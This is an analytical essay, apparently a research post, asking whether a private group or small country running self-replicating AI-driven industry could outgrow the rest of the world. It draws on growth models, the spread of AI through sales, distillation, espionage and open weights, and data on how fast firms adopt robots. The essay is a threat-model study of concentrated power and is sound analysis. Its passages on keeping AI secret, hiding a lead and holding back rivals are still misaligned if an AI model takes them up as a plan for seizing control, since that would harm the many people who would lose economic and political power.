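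Israel's small size matters less in this scenario than in Davidson's equation because Israel starts first and has far better AI than anyone else, but both advantages have to last. Davidson asked whether Kokotajlo was assuming that the government and the AI company had merged. Without a merger, Davidson pointed out, the company would trade with many more foreign firms than Israeli ones, so Israel could outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself. Kokotajlo had been imagining close cooperation, but he thinks the company might be able to outgrow the world alone.

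An earlier correction by Kokotajlo makes this harder. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world) compares two rivals to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. If one enters three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows. This happens if each rival keeps all its discoveries to itself.

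If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries speed up its rivals too. The gap between them grows only slightly, and the leader's advantage measured in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo overlooked this in 2019 and later concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead.

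So his case for a small country or a company is strongest if it makes most of the important discoveries itself and keeps them secret. That case also depends on machines doubling within weeks or a few months, as does his case against Davidson's bet.

### Why many economists doubt the acceleration

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Their main reason is that the tasks an economy does worst hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their model, all tasks are essential, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely productive at all mental work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

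Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks still need people. The historical estimates behind these forecasts are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation were half the rate implied by those answers, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

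*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article in World Commerce Review, replies that fast enough automation can overcome weak links, although the takeoff might still need decades. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do everything. A private loop can't begin until machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines, so Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are better evidence about when a loop might start than about how fast it would grow afterwards.

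The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, thinks even 30% growth a year is very unlikely. He points to farming, where one combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Such machines made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a few per cent. People now spend more on things that are harder to improve, such as health care and travel, where adding more self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster.

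A private loop doesn't need to serve diners or commuters, so this kind of bottleneck would matter less to it. Trammell and Korinek show that self-replicating machines could multiply rapidly even if consumer services still depended on people. But Jones also points out that research has to wait for experiments. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for someone to build one. Such delays are a more serious problem for the superexponential argument, which depends on technology improving faster and faster.

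Economists are cautious about growth even in a future with very capable robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which robots can do every task in autonomous factories by 2030. For that scenario, their median forecast of annual growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

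These forecasts are far below the growth implied by capital that doubles every year. One reason may be that the economists still expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, so they were probably not picturing an economy that ran without people. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally predict growth above 30% a year once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

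Any acceleration in growth would eventually end. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI research would speed up as machines replaced people, then settle at a fast but steady rate, because each round of improvement would still take time. Factories would probably reach a similar limit, since a machine needs time to build another.

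Scarce land could also stop the acceleration. In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model where land receives 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. If technology improved by 1% a year, economic growth would level off at 20% a year. From then on, a group that had pulled ahead would keep its relative lead but not widen it.

Davidson expects followers to catch up eventually if the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. The leader could prevent this by claiming new resources while still ahead. Most of these resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

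## How the technology reaches states and rival firms

States and rival firms cannot match a private group's self-replicating industry until they have AI and robots about as good as the ones that run it. They could buy the machines, rent the AI, train their own AI on its answers, take robots apart, hire the group's staff, spy on the group, or make the same discoveries themselves. The group can block some of these routes by refusing to sell its machines or rent out its AI, though it would lose money by doing so. It can do much less to stop rivals from making the discoveries independently.

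### Buying and renting

A state can get the technology most quickly by buying it. A purchased robot can start work soon after it arrives. If it can help build other robots, the state has acquired part of a self-replicating production system, though the seller keeps the drawings and production methods.

The leader can refuse to sell its technology to keep it from rivals, but Davidson thinks a country would find that hard. In Forethought's piece on outgrowing the world, he points out that the country's firms would compete to sell software and machines abroad, and its government would have to ban sales that made the country richer. A private group would find it easier to refuse, since it acts as a single seller and would keep most of its robots to build more.

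The group would still need money. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that an AI project could live off investors for about five years, citing DeepMind, which had not yet made a profit. In a later exchange with Davidson in the LessWrong comments on Forethought's piece, he expected the leader to keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second best. Customers would still buy them because everyone else's would be far worse.

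Renting AI is just as fast. A factory owner sends requests over the internet and the developer's computers send back answers, so the owner can use a model without holding a copy. The developer can cut off a customer or a whole country. Davidson suggests that the developer could also instruct its AI not to help foreign firms copy new technology.

An AI developer's refusal to serve a manufacturer matters less when other developers' models are nearly as good, because the manufacturer could go to one of them instead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a general index of AI ability in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The private group can close this channel only if its AI is well ahead of everyone else's.

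Open-weight models are even harder to withhold. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy and nobody can take it back. The Chinese company Moonshot began renting out its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and published the weights twelve days later.

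### Training on the leader's answers

A rival that can rent a model can gain much of its ability without obtaining its weights. It does this through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the time and money that independent development would. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, despite the company's regional restrictions.

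It is unclear how much rivals owe to distillation. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But researchers told Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*) that there was no evidence for the July claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's model.

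A private group could close this channel completely by never letting outsiders use its AI, but it would lose all the income from renting the AI out.

### Machines, staff and spies

Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting at least a few copies of a new robot or chip to take apart. Engineers can learn a robot's layout, parts and materials by dismantling it, but they learn much less about how to make those parts cheaply and in large numbers. One reader of Davidson's piece argued that machines designed by superintelligent AI might work on principles people could not understand, or need manufacturing processes too delicate for people to repeat. A private group could also keep its robots on its own property, at least while it had only a few sites to guard.

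Staff carry knowledge that nobody has written down. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officials. He thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. To limit leaks, a private group could pay its engineers well, bind them with contracts, or replace them with AI once it could. Nobody knows how many months a rival would save by hiring the right ten people.

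Espionage could be the fastest channel for AI, because a model's weights are a computer file and a thief who copied them would have the whole model at once. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, he said that security experts at major AI companies think China has probably already penetrated those companies. The claim is second-hand, but the experts it comes from would prefer it to be false.

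Stolen designs for physical things take longer to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. It still needed four more years to make its own bomb because it had to build the reactors and plants.

### Independent discovery

Rivals can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A private self-replicating industry would give rivals a similar hint, because people could see its factories multiplying from nearby or in satellite images.

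Keeping a model off the market does not stop others from building one like it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had similar abilities. Zhipu could still have learned from other models on sale, so the delay might be longer than five months if every leading model were secret.

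A leader can slow independent discovery mainly by depriving rivals of chips. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A leader might buy up chips, as Davidson's hypothetical company does, lobby for rules that favour it, or sabotage its rivals.

Kokotajlo thinks it all too plausible that a leader would persuade its government to merge rival companies' computers into one national project, supposedly to beat China, and put the leader's own people in charge. Davidson replied that a leader who could hold everyone else back for years would have a massive advantage, and that this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. But a group that needed its government's help to stop rivals would depend on that government.

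### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on the speed of copying comes from open-weight models, since any state or firm can download them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

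Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Most earlier models were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Davidson cites it as a case of a Chinese company copying American training methods and improving on them.

Other measures give longer lags:

- In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its own index of general ability.
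- In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for models it had tested by July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

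The last difference is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it would perform in an unfamiliar factory.

All these figures also measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model for three months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the public version would be six months behind the company. A group that never released anything would not appear in such comparisons, so its lead could be longer than anyone outside knew.

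Comparable figures for robots are hard to find, including figures on how quickly Chinese and American makers copy one another. Even a good measurement today would cover robots that mostly cannot do useful factory work yet. Robot control software could spread about as quickly as other AI models if developers published it or someone stole it. Hardware should take longer to copy, because a copier needs tools and suppliers as well as a design. The figures for AI models are therefore best treated as estimates of the delay in getting the software, which is only one of the things a copier needs.

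### Comparing the lags with doubling times

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Incumbents could still start their own self-replicating industry despite a permanent lag. If running a robot factory takes a certain level of AI ability, a follower who is always four months behind reaches that level four months after the leader. The lag would hurt incumbents more if the leader's better AI kept making its factories double faster than anyone else's.

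The table shows how much $1 trillion of private capital would grow during each delay. For comparison, Davidson estimates that everyone else owns $400 trillion.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | $1.2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 4 months | average on Epoch AI's index | $1.3 trillion | $16 trillion |
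| 6.5 months | cybersecurity | $1.5 trillion | $91 trillion |
| 10 months | longest gap on private tests | $1.8 trillion | over $1,000 trillion |
| 4 years | Soviet atomic bomb | $16 trillion | far beyond parity |

If the group's industry doubles every year, all the measured AI lags are too short for it to double once. Even a delay as long as the Soviet one would leave it with 4% of what everyone else has. By the parity formula, it would need to keep its technology to itself for 8.6 years to match them. England could not keep its textile machinery to itself that long, and AI companies have not yet done so with any technology.

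With monthly doubling, the group needs 8.6 months, which is within the eight-to-ten-month gap on private tests. The sceptic's case depends on which test best represents factory work and how long the leader had used its AI in secret. These delays cover only the time until incumbents get access to the AI. They would then have to install it, which would add to the group's head start.

### Whose factories the AI would run

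Davidson expects the technology to spread mainly because AI needs other people's workers and machines. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Its planning and design work would be most valuable when combined with labour, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. The companies would therefore sell the AI's services to, for example, German manufacturers, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions and use their existing machines to build better ones, including robots.

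The first self-replicating robots would then be in Germany, where each generation would build the next. The US government could ban the sales, but American companies would then lose a great deal of revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese rivals.

Davidson thinks that even if the robots are in Germany, a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, whereas competition between several companies might leave most of the gains with the Germans. One reader doubted that competition would have this effect, arguing that there would be few sellers and that superintelligent AI systems would be clever enough to coordinate. The reader compared the Germans to the peoples of Africa, Asia and the Americas in 1500, who had most of the world's labour and materials but did not get most of the gains from trade with Europe.

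Kokotajlo made a similar comparison with the mines, railways and factories that Europeans built in their colonies. Davidson called the analogy chilling but pointed out that the German government could tax whatever the factories produced. I give his point more weight because Germany also has courts, an army and engineers who know the plants.

 Most colonies had none of these once they had been conquered.

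The argument applies less well to a private group that wants power more than income. Such a group could keep its AI at home and expand from its own site, without training anyone else's workers. But secrecy would leave it with less starting capital. If it began with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, it would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, which would take more than three extra years at one doubling a year.

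### Whether copying would keep up

Kokotajlo's main objection is that rivals may copy the leader's technology too slowly to keep up. Suppose AI makes that technology advance at 100 times the normal speed. A rival firm still has to buy the new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and change its own production. If people do that work, it takes about as long as it does now, and the leader has newer products by the time the copy is ready.

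He also expects fewer leaks. Today thousands of people know parts of an AI company's secrets. If AI systems took over its research, there could be nobody left who knew anything important for a rival to hire or recruit as a spy. He thinks the leader could stop its AI systems from leaking much more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people, and that its better AI would protect it from hackers.

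Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected that they account for only a small part of how technology spreads. Selling products and publishing results probably matter more. He also saw no reason why copying would speed up less than invention, since copiers can use AI too and start with clues that the inventor lacked.

There is some recent evidence from software that a model some months behind the best can already copy from clues quickly and cheaply. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, worked backwards from published security fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A robot's gearbox would be harder to copy, because the copier has to make and test physical parts.

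It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides had very capable AI, while Kokotajlo had pictured superintelligent AI on one side and people on the other. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superintelligent workforces, but he doesn't expect them to have these in time.

Davidson also conceded that in an explosion of AI progress like the one in *AI 2027*, a German firm using AI six months behind the leader's might well be too slow. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. But he expects rapid software progress to run out eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's and could catch up if industrial growth still had years to go. Kokotajlo thinks the periods of rapid software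 progress and industrial growth would overlap, so Germany would get comparable AI too late. As in their disagreement over the company, the answer depends mainly on the doubling time.

### Access to AI and factory know-how

A state that downloads a model the day it comes out may still be unable to make a good ball bearing. Manufacturing depends on know-how, the practical skill that people and firms build by doing the work. The economist Ricardo Hausmann argues that technology often fails to spread because of its own nature, and that politics is only part of the explanation. In a passage in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read*, he notes that huge differences in income between countries remain even though firms can ship devices around the world in containers and post blueprints and manuals online.

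The private group would have the same problem, as the ASML example showed, because incumbents employ the people who know how to run steelworks and chip plants. But incumbents would lack whatever the group learned after its loop began to grow.

That newer knowledge might be easier to copy than a machinist's. A robot's skill at fitting a bearing could be stored as software, and anyone who obtained the file could load it into ten thousand similar robots. The group would have fewer people to keep quiet, but a single theft could give a rival what the group had taken years to learn.

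Both sides can cite the history of catch-up growth, in which poorer countries grow faster than the leaders by adopting existing technology. Japan and South Korea closed most of the gap with the United States after 1945, and China has grown much faster than the United States for decades. The sceptic's point is that these countries could copy what the leader had to invent.

But catching up took them decades, even though American firms were willing to sell them machines. China's income per person is still well under half the American level, and India's is lower. If copying a factory economy always took that long, a private group would have more than enough time even if its industry doubled only once a year.

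Incumbents are in a better position than those countries were. Postwar South Korea had to build schools, ports and heavy industry while learning to use foreign machines, whereas Germany, Japan and the United States already have these. They would be adding one new technology to industries they know well, so the decades that countries like South Korea took to catch up are probably a poor guide to how long incumbents would need. Those decades are a better guide for a country with no machine-tool makers or chip plants, because a downloaded model would have little industry to direct there.

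## How quickly large firms and states put robots to work

Once incumbents had the AI, they would still need to put it to work in their factories. The sceptic assumes they could do this as fast as the private group. Nobody has yet deployed robots capable of general factory work, so the evidence comes from simpler machines and older technologies. It suggests that most incumbents adopt new technology slowly, though a few are quick.

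### The robots that incumbents already have

About 5 million industrial robots were at work in the world's factories in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that counts robots every year. Most of these robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed task such as welding or lifting. The total grew by 9% that year, a rate that would double it in about eight years. A private self-replicating industry that began with 10,000 robots and doubled that number every year would overtake the world total in about ten years if growth elsewhere stayed at 9%.

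Yearly robot installations worldwide have grown at a similar pace, from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, as Popa reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). The numbers vary widely between countries.

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
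| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% |

China accounts for nearly all the growth in robot installations. The rest of the world installed about 249,000 robots in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. China had just over 2 million robots at the end of 2024, or 43% of the world's stock, according to the IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Europe had 821,000, the Americas 542,000 and Japan 451,000.

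Even China has room for many more factory robots. It has 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, which puts it 22nd in the world, according to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*. South Korea has 1,220 and Germany has 449, by the IFR's count.

Incumbents bought these machines when a robot could do one task and had to do it more cheaply than a worker. They would presumably buy far more of a robot that could do most of a worker's job, so growth could exceed 9% a year. The IFR's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 also mainly reflects expected demand for machines like today's.

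Incumbents also make the robots. Chinese brands sold 195,000 of the robots China installed in 2025, and foreign suppliers sold the other 159,000. The best-known foreign makers are Japanese and European firms such as Fanuc, Yaskawa and ABB. A private group that wanted robot arms quickly would probably have to buy them from one of these companies, which could sell the same arms to everyone else.

### Humanoid robots

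A private loop would need machines that can do more varied work than a welding arm. Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt, and their makers have raised output much faster. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2025). It counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to a Chinese report of Counterpoint's figures (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

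Other counts differ widely. For the same half-year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total, as 廖 reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Some counts may include small or wheeled models that others leave out. All of them show output rising fast, with China making most of it.

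A fourfold rise in a year is a doubling every six months, faster than the yearly doubling that researchers expect of an early private loop. But people build these robots, and most of the robots are used outside manufacturing. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 13%, about 2,900 robots, went into manufacturing. The world's factories probably installed more than 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months.

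### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla is the most discussed candidate for a private loop because it has capital, car factories and its own AI, and because its chief executive, Elon Musk, has set very high targets for its Optimus humanoid. Musk told staff in March 2025 that he hoped to make about 5,000 that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, of which Tesla shipped 1%, or about 130 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The American start-up Figure AI shipped 2%, and the Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree shipped 39% and 32%.

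Tesla has since sped up Optimus production. This table compares its reported output and targets with two other rates. The Tesla figures come from *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

| | Robots a week |
|---|---|
| Optimus, April to June 2026 | a few dozen |
| Optimus, August 2026 | several hundred |
| Optimus target for the end of 2026 | over 1,000 |
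| Optimus target, eventually | about 20,000 |
| AgiBot's average, January to June 2026 | about 370 |
| All industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025 | about 11,600 |

In August, Tesla's output was therefore probably close to that of the world's largest humanoid maker. If Tesla reached its eventual target, it would make more robots a year than factories worldwide now install. The sceptic's comparison with 5 million existing robots would soon be much weaker, since Tesla could build that many in five years at that rate.

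Tesla's Optimus robots are not ready for wide use. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in its factories stay in supervised areas and do tasks that engineers have specifically programmed. Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said Tesla still had to improve the AI and the hands, and make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

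Tesla's experience is also evidence of how fast a large firm can convert a factory. It stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and by October it had installed most of a robot line in their place and begun early production. Musk said reaching the full rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. If all goes well, the line will reach full output about a year and a half after the last car was made. In that time, a $1 trillion self-replicating loop that doubled yearly would not quite triple, and would still be worth less than 1% of what everyone else owns. If it doubled monthly, it would be worth far more than everything everyone else owns.

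This delay lengthens a private group's head start only to the extent that incumbents take longer than the group would, and the group would face much of the same delay. Its engineers would have to solve the same problems with hands and gears, and permits and grid connections slow down all builders. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest of them limits output, as 易 explains in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Huxiu. A small group would have less influence over parts suppliers than Tesla, which built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter by its own count (Tesla, 2026).

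Tesla is also an incumbent by most standards. It expects to spend about $20 billion on capital projects across all its businesses in 2026, according to 易's report. That is one-fiftieth of the $1 trillion seed in Davidson's example.

### What states are doing on purpose

China has had a national policy of adopting robots for about ten years. It installed around 70,000 industrial robots in 2015, and yearly installations have since grown about fivefold, doubling roughly every four years. This is probably the best record of a large state that set out to automate in peacetime. That growth is far slower than a yearly doubling, though Chinese factories were buying single-task machines while they still had plenty of workers.

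A Chinese government plan from January 2023 aimed to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker between 2020 and 2025. By the IFR's figures at the time, China had nearly done this by 2023, going from 246 robots per 10,000 workers in 2020 to 470. The later figure of 166 uses updated data on the size of China's workforce, so it can't be compared with the earlier ones. The number of robots installed is the safer guide because it doesn't depend on how workers are counted.

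China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth. Chinese officials call this "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot or a vehicle. Takayuki Ito, then president of the IFR, told Automate UK that thousands of regional and industry plans now have to follow the national one. This gives provincial officials who want promotion a reason to find factories that will take robots. That incentive may lead to waste, but it also removes some of the hesitation that slows adoption elsewhere.

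In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a state venture fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) from local governments and private investors. The fund covers several advanced technologies and runs for 20 years, so it averages about $7 billion a year, roughly a third of Tesla's planned capital spending in 2026. Local subsidies and bank loans add to this, but the fund alone could not pay for a state-run self-replicating industry large enough to matter.

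The plan may not speed up ordinary automation much either. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, which is slower than in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But in 2025, Chinese car makers installed 38% more robots than in 2024, and the metal and machinery industry installed 44% more. The metal and machinery figure matters more here because a self-replicating industry consists largely of metalworking and machine building. Installations in textiles fell by 92%, so a national plan evidently doesn't make every industry buy more robots every year.

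The United States has relied more on research funding and trade policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to invest in robotics and new manufacturing methods, and to look for weak points in the supply of American robots and drones. The plan set no target or budget for installing robots. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, a legal step towards tariffs. American factories import most of their robots, so tariffs would make automation more expensive at first, even if they eventually brought more robot makers to the country.

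### Why earlier technologies took decades

The strongest historical evidence against the sceptic is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. A private loop worth $1 billion that doubled every year would match the rest of the world in less than half that time.

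But the average includes many poor countries and old technologies such as steamships. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri showed that poor countries had become quicker to start using new technologies relative to rich ones, but had fallen further behind in how heavily they used them. Robots fit this pattern. Nearly every industrial country has some, but Germany installed fewer than 25,000 in 2025 and China installed fourteen times as many.

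In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly factories in a rich country, the United States, switched to electric motors. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. A steam-powered mill drove all its machines through shafts and belts, and replacing them didn't pay while they still worked. Many owners first put in one large electric motor and kept the shafts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings. This layout required building a new factory and learning how to run it.

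This puts incumbents at a disadvantage, because a private group would start with new buildings and no shafts. David found that the fastest-growing industries electrified first, since they were building new plants anyway. But this also suggests that old plants would be less of an obstacle in a boom. If incumbents' industry doubled in size, half of it would be new, even if they left every old factory unchanged.

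### Delays that a private group would avoid

A new private group could also open a robot factory on an empty site, with no existing workforce to negotiate with. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a six-year contract that rules out fully automated terminals. Large firms could avoid such negotiations by building new plants instead of converting old ones, though their unions might still strike at the old plants.

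Managers hesitate even when workers don't object. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) found, from a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, that only about 2% had used robots between 2016 and 2018. Those firms were disproportionately large, which matters for the sceptic's case because large firms own most of the capital. The survey predates today's AI, so it's better evidence of who adopts first than of how many would adopt now.

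Caution can also be sensible. McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), found that American manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, with older firms losing the most, though many adopters later did better than their rivals. A manager whose pay depends on this year's results, and who expects a bad year or two, may prefer to let a competitor go first. The private group would have no existing production to disrupt.

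States must also follow rules on spending public money, which can slow them down. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were taking an average of almost 12 years to deliver even a first usable version. That is longer than the 8.6 years in which a $1 trillion loop that doubled yearly could match the rest of the world. Developing weapons is harder than buying robots, but a state that ran its own loop through ordinary procurement could easily lose several years.

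### Whether AI would shorten the delay

The sceptic can reply that these histories describe people learning to use a new technology, whereas AI could do much of the learning itself. It could plan a factory conversion in days, design the new layout and write instructions for every worker. Sexton (2025) reports in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* that carmakers including General Motors, Hyundai and Mercedes-Benz already use Nvidia software to simulate whole factories before changing them. Engineers can also train robots much faster in simulation.

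Humanoids might make a redesign unnecessary, since they can stand where people stand now. In January 2026, the Chinese company Galbot launched a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy industrial work. By March it had passed its acceptance tests on a production line at CATL, a very large battery maker, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. That two-month wait was far shorter than the decades that electric motors took.

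Putting a robot in a person's place is like using a large electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts. It is quick to do, but most of the gain comes later, when someone builds a factory with no aisles, lighting or human-sized workstations. A private group could build such a factory from the start.

AI also can't shorten every step. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks, because it lacks robot data comparable to what its cars collect on the road. To learn how long a gearbox lasts, engineers have to run it for a long time or find a reliable way to wear it out faster. A good plan still needs approval from a board or a ministry, whose members may disagree about whether they want it.

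The sceptic can be right even if incumbents take some time to adopt robots. American factories took nearly forty years to get half their power from electric motors. If AI cut a transition of that length to less than 8.6 years, a $1 trillion loop that doubled yearly would still be below parity when incumbents began. Incumbents would have to adopt robots about five times as fast as factories adopted electric motors, which seems achievable because newer technologies already spread faster and AI can do much of the planning. If the loop doubled monthly, incumbents would have to move more than fifty times as fast, and the time needed for gearbox tests and board meetings alone could make that impossible.

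### Whether one fast incumbent is enough

Average adoption times may be the wrong measure, because one large incumbent that adopted quickly could stop a private group from dominating even if all the others were slow. Suppose a state holds a fifth of the incumbents' $400 trillion and starts two years after a private group that began with $1 trillion. By then the group has grown to $4 trillion and the state has $80 trillion. If both then double yearly, the group keeps about 5% of their combined capital, compared with 1% if every incumbent had started after two years.

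Even a fast incumbent has to be big. If a firm with $1 trillion started two years late, the private group would hold four-fifths of their combined capital. Few firms could overcome that lead alone, although some have deployed robots on the scale of a state. Sexton reports that Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses by 2024. That is more than all the industrial robots in the Americas, but most of Amazon's are simple machines that move shelves. Amazon took about twelve years to reach that number after it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012.

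That purchase also shows how quickly others can respond when the leader stops selling. After Amazon kept Kiva's robots for itself, a warehouse company that had depended on them developed its own, and that project became Locus Robotics. Other firms soon sold similar machines. But the robot they had to replace was fairly simple, and Amazon's robots, unlike self-replicating machines, weren't building more of themselves while competitors caught up.

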